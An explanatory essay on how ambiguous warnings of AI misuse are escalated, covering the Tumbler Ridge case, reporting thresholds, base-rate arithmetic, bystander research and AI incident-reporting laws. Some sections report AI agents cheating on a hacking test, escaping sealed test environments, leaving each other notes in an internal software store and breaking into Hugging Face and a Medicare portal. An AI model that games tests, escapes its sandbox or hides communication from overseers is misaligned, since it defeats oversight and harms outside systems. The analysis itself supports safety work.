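# Presenting ambiguous warnings of AI misuse to senior decision-makers

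## What an ambiguous warning is and how it travels upward

An ambiguous warning is a report of possible harm whose evidence fits both a real threat and a harmless explanation. Companies that build AI systems routinely receive such reports from automated filters that scan what people type into chatbots, human reviewers who read the conversations the filters pick out, and engineers who watch how new models behave in tests. Government agencies also receive warnings from these companies, researchers and the public. Most warnings come to nothing, but a few describe the early stage of something serious. The people who see them first seldom have the authority to stop a test, call the police or delay a product, so somebody has to take the report to a person who does. Passing a report to someone with more authority is called escalation, while referral means passing it outside the organisation, for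 instance to the police or a regulator.

The ambiguity is in the evidence, which a careful writer can still describe exactly. A careless writer can make even strong evidence sound vague. Senior people often get doubtful evidence described in vague terms, and it is hard for them to tell whether the evidence or the wording is making the warning unclear.

### Three kinds of warning

Some warnings concern suspected misuse, where a person seems to be using an AI system to cause or prepare harm. In June 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, identified the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, whom police suspect of killing eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February. According to The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago*, the company considered referring the case to police, judged that it did not meet the company's threshold, and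 banned the account. Violent text in such an account may be planning, fiction or venting.

Other warnings concern a dangerous capability, meaning an ability of an AI system that could enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. The evidence usually comes from tests, which can mislead. ExploitGym, for example, tests whether a model can retrieve a hidden answer by finding and exploiting a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 many of the agents (models that work through a task on their own, using software tools) taking this test already had the right answer because they had cheated. A correct answer could therefore mean that a model was good at breaking into software, or only that it was good at finding answers.

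The remaining kind is unexpected behaviour by a system under test, which includes several of the best-documented cases of 2026. The agents in that July test were supposed to stay inside sealed computer environments. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. In June, another OpenAI agent that staff had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

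No user meant any harm in these cases, but they bear on misuse because reports of misuse follow the same path and their handovers go wrong in similar ways. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concedes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories. Its remedy is to add an escalation protocol for misbehaving models to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's notice went to an inbox that took security tip-offs from anyone, and a report about a human attacker using a chatbot could well have landed there too. One difference is that a company can halt its own test without permission, whereas a report about a user raises questions of privacy and policing.

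### The path in five steps

A warning passes through detection, triage, escalation, decision and follow-up. The Medicare case provides the fullest public record of this process. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in the Australian parliament. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the date when the agency told the country's cyber security centre.

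| Date (2026, Australian time) | Who held the report | Time since the previous line |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Nobody; the agent enters the portal | – |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team | up to 54 days |
| 10 September | An unread inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | at least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's cybersecurity team | about 36 hours |
| 14 September | The agency's technology executives | 3 days, with a weekend |
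| 15 September | The Australian Cyber Security Centre | 1 day |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and national coordinating bodies | about 4 days |

The Prime Minister's office heard of the breach three months after it happened, but only nine days of that delay were within the Australian government. The long waits came earlier, before anyone noticed the breach and then while OpenAI held the report.

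At detection, a monitoring tool or a front-line reviewer holds the warning. Context is the detail most easily lost at this step, because an alert records little beyond what triggered it. On 27 June a tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network entry points in turn. The alert alone could not have shown that agents were also leaving one another notes, which a separate internal team had seen an agent do in late May. The delay at this step lasts until somebody looks in the right place. For the Medicare breach, this took a retrospective review across "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

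Whoever is on duty does the triage and decides whether the report deserves anyone else's time. OpenAI's responders did well up to a point on 27 June. They traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, both as an improvised message board and as a route into the network. On-call staff then advised that the run did not have to stop. A harmless explanation was easy to find, since ExploitGym has models attack software and some attack-like traffic is expected. Doubt tends to get lost at this stage because the next person receives a status ("no need to stop") without the second most likely explanation. The delay depends on how often someone opens the queue. At Services Australia that was once a day, and the staff who opened OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon began checking the claim on Monday.

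A manager who escalates a report must shorten it for busier people, and crucial information can be lost. When Artifactory failed and OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed, by the company's own account, although its responders had identified one eight days earlier. The leaders saw an outage and a compromised server, and their teams repaired both. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents were back on the internet. In Canberra, OpenAI's email described a model that had made a government server carry out instructions without a password, read parts of internal files and created a test file of its own. The tabled documents show that the agency's security chief gave fellow executives "an initial heads-up" about "a potential vulnerability". That phrase suggests a weakness that someone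 might exploit, but the email described one that an AI system had already exploited. Both handovers were quick, but they left senior people working on a smaller problem than the one their staff had seen.

When senior managers decide what to do with the report, their subordinates' objections can be lost, and sometimes there is no agreed account of who decided. Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*'s anonymous sources, reports that about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to call the police about the Tumbler Ridge account. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports an allegation that staff recommended alerting the police and the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies it. Decisions are often delayed because managers want to know more first. OpenAI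 had the Medicare breach on file for at least 29 days before it wrote to anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*), which suggests that it had waited to learn more.

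Whoever carries out the decision starts the follow-up, but after that often nobody is responsible for the report, and nobody connects the next piece of evidence to the closed case. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an intruder had been in its systems. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes how OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Within the previous two months, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, turn a software store into a message board and take that store over. The company connected its agents with the break-in only after a new alert on 19 July and another day of investigation.

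### False alarms, misses and base rates

A false alarm is a warning with no real threat behind it. A miss is a real threat that nobody warned of, or that somebody warned of without effect. Reviewers who report every odd conversation will miss few threats but overwhelm their managers with false alarms. If they wait for proof instead, they will raise fewer false alarms but miss more threats. A false alarm is not necessarily anyone's mistake. If the evidence justified a closer look, the reviewer was right to ask for one, even if the user turned out to be only a student.

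The number of false alarms to expect depends on the base rate, the share of cases of a given kind that turn out to be real threats. Among people who ask a chatbot alarming questions, that share is presumably tiny, because students, novelists and the curious far outnumber attackers. If so, even an accurate filter will flag mostly harmless people, because wrongly flagging a small fraction of the many innocent users produces more reports than catching most of the few attackers. The base rate is only a starting point for judging a particular report, because the report's details may raise or lower the odds considerably. When the possible harm is very large, a low probability is also not enough to decide what to do.

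Low base rates also affect how people handle the reports they receive. Tom's Hardware notes that Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for government services, acknowledged that the inbox that received OpenAI's email was prone to hoaxes. Staff who find mostly hoaxes in an inbox have some reason to open it only once a day, but a genuine message may then go unread for up to a day.

### Signals and noise

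Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how a well-informed organisation can still be surprised. Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, asked why the Japanese attack of December 1941 caught the United States unprepared when American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes. To explain this, she distinguished signals from noise. A signal is evidence that points to the danger that is actually coming. Noise is everything else that arrives with it, including irrelevant, incomplete or contradictory reports, and reports that point convincingly to some other danger.

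Before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials saw many of the signals but had difficulty knowing which reports were the signals. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* recounts that they had intelligence pointing to Pearl Harbor as a possible target, but also to Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines. Earlier indications of an attack had come to nothing and lowered their guard, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would begin a war it could not hope to win. RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019) therefore simplifies the theory a little too much when it describes a failure to see the signals amid the noise.

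This is why a warning that looks clear afterwards did not look clear at the time. After the attack, a reader knows which target mattered and can discard the reports about Siberia. The few that remain seem to form an obvious sequence. Nobody could sort the reports this way in November 1941, because the attack had not yet happened. Investigators who forget this will blame people for missing what only the outcome revealed, an error that psychologists call hindsight bias. OpenAI's admission that its own early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" begins "With the benefit of hindsight".

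Noise does not excuse every missed warning, though. In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, Blum and Paté-Cornell (2016) applied a formal model for updating probabilities as evidence comes in to Pearl Harbor. They found that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information, which analysts misinterpreted. They also argue that this kind of reasoning would have helped the people in charge, because the possible attacks had grave consequences even though each was fairly unlikely. On their account, some of the failure lay in how analysts weighed evidence they already had, which an organisation can improve.

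Muddled evidence was only part of the trouble. In his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, partly reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling lists more ordinary causes of surprise: procrastination, drawn-out internal disagreement, and contingencies that "everyone assumes somebody else is taking care of". He adds that people tend not to rise to an occasion until they are sure it is one, by which time it is usually too late.

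### The linked accounts

An invented case shows how these difficulties affect a single message. On a Thursday afternoon, two reviewers at an AI company notice five accounts that share a payment card. Over eleven days, the accounts have sent the company's chatbot about sixty questions, all on one hazardous subject. Most of the questions could come from a university syllabus, and the accounts date from just after the start of term. A handful go further than a course would normally require, and one user reworded a question three times after the chatbot refused it, as either an attacker or a stubborn student might. The users may be a study group splitting the cost of a subscription, or several people who have divided up the preparation for an attack. One reviewer leans towards coursework, and the other is unsure.

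Their team lead does not want to start a panic over somebody's homework. That evening she writes to six executives: the chief executive and the heads of security, legal affairs, policy, product and research. Her message reads, in full:

> Some concerning activity, flagging for awareness.

Nothing in it is false. But none of the six can learn from it:

- what the reviewers saw, on how many accounts and over how long
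- that there is a harmless explanation, and what it is
- how likely the reviewers think an attack is, and how good they think their evidence is
- how much harm could follow if the worse explanation is the true one
- what the team has checked already and what it could still find out by Friday
- whether the five accounts are still open
- what she wants done, by when, and by which of them
- what will happen if nobody replies.

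The words "for awareness" make matters worse because the six executives will take them to mean that no reply is needed, and each can assume that one of the others is handling it. The team lead, meanwhile, can believe she has escalated it. The message will be forgotten if the accounts belong to students. If they do not, an investigator will find it within a day or two, and it will look like a warning that six executives ignored, even though it gave them nothing to act on when they received it on Thursday evening.

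## Deciding in advance what must be reported

The team lead in the invented case had no rule for which accounts she had to report, so she had to decide for herself whether five people who were probably students deserved a chief executive's attention. She compromised by half-reporting them. A reporting threshold is a rule, set in advance, for which reports staff must escalate or refer. With a threshold, she would only have had to decide whether the accounts fitted a description, which is an easier question and less embarrassing to get wrong.

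An organisation needs at least two of these rules, one for telling a manager and one for telling the police, because a mistaken police referral can do much more harm. Escalating a harmless account takes up half an hour of a manager's time, but referring it to the police may send officers to the home of someone who was writing a novel. The threshold for telling a manager should therefore be well below the threshold for telling the police. If a company writes down only the higher threshold, its reviewers have to guess what to do with every case below it.

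### The terms of a threshold

Rules about violence tend to use the same four terms. Credibility is whether the person means the threat and could carry it out. Severity is how much harm would follow. An identifiable target is a particular person, school or building. Imminence is how soon the harm could come.

A single case can score very differently on each of the four terms. If the five linked accounts belong to attackers, the severity is extreme. Credibility is doubtful, because coursework would explain most of the questions, and the reviewers have seen neither a target nor a date. A rule that required all four terms, or only credibility and imminence, would let the team lead drop the matter.

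Rules that require every term to be present are also stricter than they look. Suppose that reviewers reading a real attacker's conversations recognise each term 80% of the time, and that their mistakes on different terms are independent. They would then find two required terms in 64% of real cases (0.8 × 0.8) and all four in only 41%. In practice, mistakes probably overlap, so reviewers would miss fewer cases than this. Still, a term can be absent for reasons unrelated to danger, most obviously because people do not tell a chatbot everything they intend. The alternative is to let the terms offset one another, so that weaker evidence is enough when the possible harm is greater. The linked accounts might well pass such a rule, but it is harder to apply consistently, and reviewers would need worked examples.

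It also matters whether a rule uses "may" or "must". According to CADE's summary in *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI's public position in 2025 was that it "may contact law enforcement" if its moderators found an imminent threat to someone. A rule worded with "may" only defines which cases staff are allowed to refer, so somebody still has to decide whether to refer each one, under the pressures that a threshold is supposed to remove.

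By April 2026 OpenAI had firmer wording and a fuller account of who applies it. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process in which automated systems flag conversations, using tools such as classifiers (programs trained to sort text into categories) and blocklists. Trained reviewers then read each flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the case, ban the user or send the case up for a deeper investigation, in which staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies the police. The post does not identify who makes the final decision, which is one of the main points in dispute over Tumbler Ridge.

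### The Tumbler Ridge decision

In a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed that an automated system had detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025 (O'Leary, 2026). Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer it because staff, from what they could see at the time, "did not identify credible and imminent planning". O'Leary also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used a second account. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then referred it to the police.

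The attack took place on 10 February 2026. According to the authorities, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and finally herself.

Most of what is known about the review comes from the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises the *Wall Street Journal* report. Over several days, Van Rootselaar had described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated the case, and some took the posts as a sign of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police. A company spokeswoman told the newspaper that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Her wording differs slightly from O'Leary's, which refers to planning.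 A reviewer who looks for planning applies a narrower test, because a person can pose a risk without having planned anything.

Mother Jones' more recent *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar later told the chatbot that on the banned account she had named a famous real-world mall as the target and herself as the attacker. She also claimed that the scenario had not been real. If her description is accurate, the reviewers could see a named target and attacker, along with a plausible claim that it was fiction. However, the description is her own summary after the event, and OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

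In 30 complaints filed on 2 September 2026, witnesses to the shooting go further. They allege, as Bond reported, that OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team judged the conversations a credible threat against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy under Chris Lehane, overruled the recommendation. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone in his chain of command made the decision with the approval of the chief executive, Sam Altman. It makes this claim "on information and belief", which means that the plaintiff believes it but cannot yet document it.

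Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane took part in the original referral decision. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him, that none of the investigators report to Lehane, and that political and public relations considerations play no part. His published remarks do not say who made the decision. British Columbia's own lawsuit, filed on 21 September, alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel (2026) in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested any of these allegations.

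The right remedy depends on which version is true. If the reviewers applied the test honestly and the case fell short, the test was at fault, and OpenAI was right to rewrite it. If they found that the case met the test and executives overruled them, rewording the test would not have helped. The company would instead need a rule about who may overrule a reviewer and what they must record when they do, and staff would need their own way to object.

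### The courts and the inquest

The documents that could settle the question are still not public. The September plaintiffs want all of OpenAI's internal records on the decision, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026). David Eby, then British Columbia's premier, blamed the new suits on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). By 18 September, the company had filed dozens of motions to dismiss the victims' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses, police and health services are (Weichel, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

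The province replied in November that the most important evidence is in the United States. *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US* (Capriel, 2026) identifies that evidence as the chat logs and the company's internal review records. British Columbia was changing governments that month. *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (CityNews, 2026) reports that Niki Sharma, the departing attorney general, publicly asked the incoming premier to confirm that the suit would continue.

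On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the public release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes narrow redactions of material such as operational advice on explosives and other weapons. Outsiders should be able to judge from the logs how alarming the conversations were. The logs will not show what the reviewers recommended or who turned them down, which would be in the review records.

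A coroner's inquest may examine some of the same questions. British Columbia's chief coroner, Jatinder Baidwan, has said that it will consider the role of AI. He announced the inquest on 3 March and said that the public would have access to all the evidence presented, but Western Standard's *BC chief coroner announces independent inquest into Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that he had no timeline for its start.

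### Imminence and long preparation

The attack came about eight months after the ban, so staff who saw no imminent danger in June 2025 may well have been correct in the ordinary sense of "imminent". The test still failed to identify the user as someone the police should know about.

Much of the known preparation took place in between. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that Van Rootselaar uploaded a photograph of a large ammunition magazine she had printed in September 2025, and asked about materials for a rifle accessory that December. In October 2026 the FBI arrested James Cody Bryant, a man from Washington state. Prosecutors accuse Bryant of giving her advice and money during the final six months. (Court filings by Bryant's lawyers use the pronoun "she".) Bryant has pleaded not guilty.

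An imminence test therefore tends to screen out people who are still planning, when there is most time to stop them. Waiting until the danger is close works only if somebody is still watching, and in this case OpenAI had closed the account it knew about and did not know about the other one.

The test still has advantages. Reviewers can judge a threat for tonight more reliably than one for next year, and the police can act on it. The test also protects the many people who write violent fiction or say things in anger. American law may have encouraged it too. The Stored Communications Act restricts what providers may disclose about their users' communications, with an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI cited the act when it tried to keep the chat logs sealed, but CityNews reported that the judge found the company had not shown that the act applies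 to ChatGPT. If other courts agree, companies have more freedom to refer less urgent cases than they may have assumed, although one ruling in a dispute about sealing is weak support for a new policy.

OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary told the minister that the criteria now allow for users who never mention the target, means or timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today. Yet the rule published two months later still requires a risk that is imminent and credible, so "imminent" must now cover an attack that was eight months away. This broader meaning probably catches more planners, but it gives new reviewers little guidance, and careful reviewers could disagree about whether an account qualifies.

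A clearer rule would use imminence to set how fast to report and the other terms to determine whether to report. A threat to act tonight would require a telephone call, and a credible plan with no date would require a written report within the week.

### What a lower bar costs

If a company lowers its bar for reporting, it will report more innocent people to the police. Suppose, hypothetically, that its filters flag 10,000 accounts, 5 of which belong to people preparing an attack. Good reviewers might pass on 80% of the real cases and only 2% of the others, which comes to 4 real cases and about 200 innocent people.

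The reviewers will pass on 4 of the 5 real attackers and 2% of the 9,995 harmless users, which is about 200 people. Only about 2% of the roughly 204 accounts they pass on will belong to real attackers. That share is low because only 0.05% of the flagged accounts belong to attackers. The reviewers have not done badly, since an account they pass on is about forty times as likely to belong to an attacker as a randomly chosen flagged account.

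A second check changes the result considerably if its mistakes are independent of the first's. If it is equally accurate and is run only on the 204 accounts the first check flagged, it keeps 80% of the 4 real cases, or 3.2 on average, and 2% of the 200 harmless ones, or about 4. That leaves about 7 accounts, of which about 44% are real. The company could also run both checks on all 10,000 accounts and pass on any that either check flags, which in effect lowers the threshold for reporting.

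| Rule for passing an account on | Real cases passed on (of 5) | Harmless users passed on | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 5 | 9,995 | 0.05% |
| Either of two independent checks | 4.8 | about 396 | 1.2% |
| One check | 4 | about 200 | 2% |
| Both of two independent checks | 3.2 | about 4 | 44% |

When both checks must agree, the company misses an average of 1.8 of the 5 attackers, compared with 1 under a single check. Whether the second check is worth adding depends on what happens to the escalated accounts. A 2% chance of a mass shooting is ample reason to have a specialist read the rest of someone's conversations, but a much weaker reason to send armed officers to their house. Each measure has its own action threshold, the probability of a real threat above which the measure is worth taking.

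An independent second review is also hard to get. A colleague who reads the same transcript with the first reviewer's note attached tends to make the same mistakes. If the second reviewer wrongly flags half of the harmless users the first one flagged, about 100 of them remain and the share of real cases rises only from 2% to 3%. A better check adds something new, such as payment records, the history of linked accounts, or a specialist who has not seen the first verdict.

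Nobody knows the true base rate, and the result depends heavily on it. If 50 of the 10,000 accounts belonged to real attackers, about 17% of the accounts flagged by a single check would be theirs. A company can improve its guess by recording what became of the cases it referred, but it will rarely learn what became of the ones it dismissed.

The best independent evidence is sometimes held by another organisation. *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar. The Decoder adds that she had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. That simulation and a mall scenario on another platform would have been stronger evidence together than separately. British Columbia's claim that one call could have prevented the shooting is still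 unproven, because nobody can say how the police would have responded. But the police could have compared the reported information with what they already knew, which OpenAI could not do.

A company cannot ask the police what they know about a user without telling them about the user. One way around this is to put an outside assessor between the company and the police. The Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC notes that Solomon and Altman reportedly discussed protocols under which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations and advise whether to notify the police. These experts could give a second opinion before the company gave the police a user's name, though they would still be reading private conversations.

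Some critics object to compelled reporting in principle, as well as to its error rate. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asked in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state". Better filters would reduce the number of innocent people whom companies report, but they would not resolve her concern, because everyone's conversations would still be open to inspection.

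### Cases just below the line

In June 2025 OpenAI treated a case that had divided its staff much as it would treat any other serious breach of its rules. It banned the user, Van Rootselaar, and, in the words of Mother Jones, "moved on". She learned of the ban by email, which alerted her that the company had noticed her. She soon returned on a second account and used it for the next eight months.

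A ban may still be right, since the alternative is to keep serving someone who may be preparing an attack. But it does not settle whether the person was dangerous, which is what divided the reviewers. A case that falls just short of the reporting threshold also needs a date for a second review, a serious effort to notice if the user comes back, and a file that stays open so that reviewers can add new evidence.

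OpenAI has promised parts of this. O'Leary committed the company to better detection of returning users, with priority for the highest-risk offenders, and to periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems. CityNews' *Eby says OpenAI's Altman will apologize to Tumbler Ridge, B.C* (2026) reported that, according to Solomon, Altman also promised to apply the new standards to cases the company had flagged earlier. That last promise matters because changing a threshold doesn't correct past misjudgments unless the company reopens the old files.

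For the company with the five linked accounts, a short written rule might read:

> If the worse explanation of a warning would mean deaths, staff should tell the duty manager the same day, even when the harmless explanation is more likely. They should get a second opinion from someone who has not seen the first. If both reviewers find the worse explanation credible, staff should refer the case. If the harm could come within days, they should refer it on one opinion and keep checking. If a case does not meet these conditions, they should write down what would have changed the answer and read the file again within 30 days.

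Under this rule, the team lead would have had to report the accounts on Thursday, without needing to claim that they were dangerous. Nobody would have called the police that evening because of one reworded question. The 30 days and the two opinions are arbitrary, and a company with a large caseload might need other figures. The exact figures matter less than choosing them before the company has a particular user in mind.

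### What the law requires

Three recent sets of rules require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain events to the authorities. The rules mainly cover incidents that have already happened.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the bill legislators passed in 2025, the reporting period began when a developer learned of an incident, or of facts supporting a reasonable belief that one had happened. Amendments in 2026 brought the law's definitions close to California's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act. Signatories report serious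 incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does a warning of future harm count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from unauthorised access to a model's weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Only in the case of the deceptive model |
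| RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | Broadly as in California |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a serious cybersecurity breach; a death; serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2, 5, 10 and 15 days respectively | No, but a reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to past harm does |

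An ambiguous warning about a user falls outside all three. The five linked accounts have hurt nobody, and no model has misbehaved, so the company would not have to report them to the authorities even if its staff thought an attack fairly likely. The Tumbler Ridge account would not have qualified under SB 53 either, had the law been in force in June 2025, because a school shooting does not meet California's definition of a catastrophic risk, even after it has happened. The definition requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and it covers only a short list of dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

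California law may require a developer to report that a model deceived it to escape monitoring, even if no one has been harmed yet. This does not apply if the deception occurred in a test designed to provoke it. Staff may disagree about whether the model deceived anyone and whether the risk increased, so an ambiguous warning can raise the question of whether the developer has a legal duty to report.

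The rules also cover some cases where it is uncertain what has already happened. Under the EU code, a company that reasonably suspects its model contributed to a death must report it within 10 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement, without waiting for proof. Companies therefore have reason to record when anyone first suspected an incident, and to decide beforehand who may declare that one has occurred. OpenAI kept the Medicare breach to itself for at least 29 days. If a similar breach had happened in Europe and counted as serious, the code would have required a first report within 5 days of the company becoming aware of its model's involvement.

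SB 53 uses imminence as suggested above. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police, within 24 hours. The developer must report less urgent incidents to the state within 15 days.

Canadian politicians have asked for a legal threshold for reporting suspected misuse that has not yet caused harm. Eby called for a consistent national standard on when AI companies must alert the authorities, and Sean Fraser, the justice minister, warned that the government would make changes if OpenAI did not, according to *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). CIPPIC points out that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when it detects alarming behaviour. A national standard would stop companies from applying different rules to the same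 conduct. Legislators would still have to choose a row in the table of checks, and if they punished companies only for missing attackers, companies would have a strong incentive to report hundreds of harmless users.

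## Giving the warning to one named person

With a reporting threshold, the team lead would have known that she had to report the five linked accounts, but not whom to tell. She wrote to six executives, which probably felt safer than writing to one because someone was sure to see the message even if the others were busy. But six recipients can make up for one another's inaction only if each is still fairly likely to act, and decades of experiments suggest that people are less likely to act when they know that others could.

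### Why groups leave a vague threat alone

Two processes can lead a group to ignore a threat that worries its members. In diffusion of responsibility, each member is less ready to act when others could act too, and assumes that somebody else is dealing with the threat. In pluralistic ignorance, each member is privately unsure whether anything is wrong, sees that the others look calm, and decides that there is no danger. The others look calm because they are doing the same thing.

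The team lead's message made both more likely. Each executive could see five other names on it. If nobody replied, each could also assume that the other five had read the message and were not worried.

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané began to study these processes after Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York in 1964. Newspapers reported that 38 neighbours had watched the attack and done nothing. Manning, Levine and Collins (2007), in *The Kitty Genovese Murder and the Social Psychology of Helping*, found no evidence for this account, but the experiments do not depend on it.

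In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané isolated the first process. They put each student alone in a small room to discuss college life with other students over an intercom. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the students could not consult one another, and the experimenter said he would not be listening. The first speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn he began to stammer, asked for help, choked and fell silent. His voice and the other students' voices were recordings, so the only thing that varied was how many people the student believed were listening.

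| Who the student thought could hear the seizure | Went for help before it ended | Went for help within six minutes | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student alone | 85% | 100% | 52 seconds |
| The student and one other | 62% | 85% | 93 seconds |
| The student and four others | 31% | 62% | 166 seconds |

The students who did not respond were concerned about the victim. When the experimenter came in, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. They were still undecided about helping more than they were opposed to it. Students responded no faster or slower when the other listener was said to have medical experience.

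*Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) is a closer parallel for an ambiguous danger than the intercom study, in which there was little doubt that the man was ill. Male students at Columbia University filled in a questionnaire in a waiting room while smoke began to come through a vent in the wall. It could have been a fire or a fault in the ventilation. Of 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported the smoke, half of them within about two minutes of noticing it. Another ten students each waited with two actors who glanced at the smoke, shrugged and went on writing. Only one of the ten reported it. The other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and carried on with the questionnaire.

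Latané and Darley also ran eight groups of three students, with no actors. If each student had decided independently and been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in three of the eight groups (38%). Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke offered harmless explanations such as steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suggested that it was a "truth gas" to make them answer honestly. Most claimed that the other people in the room had not influenced them.

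Giving the warning to one named person deals with diffusion of responsibility, because that person can no longer assume the task is someone else's. It does less to counter pluralistic ignorance, because a named executive who sees that her colleagues are calm may still conclude that nothing is wrong. The sender therefore also has to say plainly that the reviewers are worried and disagree.

### When crowds do help

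The early experiments were small, with only 13 students in some conditions, but later work broadly supports them. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from studies with more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of other bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but consistent effect.

The bystander effect was weaker when the bystanders were not strangers. It was also weaker in dangerous emergencies, when an attacker was present, and when the helper risked physical injury. Fischer and colleagues suggest that people recognise a dangerous emergency more quickly and with less doubt. If they are right, a group is most likely to neglect an ambiguous report, such as one that might describe either coursework or an attack.

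Street camera footage is much more encouraging. For *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Philpot and colleagues studied recordings of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Lancaster and Cape Town. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by holding back an aggressor or comforting the victim. On average, nearly four people intervened. Somebody was more likely to help when more people were present.

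These findings can be reconciled, because the experimenters usually measured whether one particular person helped, while Philpot and colleagues measured whether anybody did. A crowd can make each member less likely to help without making the victim less likely to get help. For example, using Darley and Latané's figures, if five listeners each had a 31% chance of responding before the seizure ended, and acted independently, there would be an 84% chance that at least one responded, almost the same as for one listener alone.

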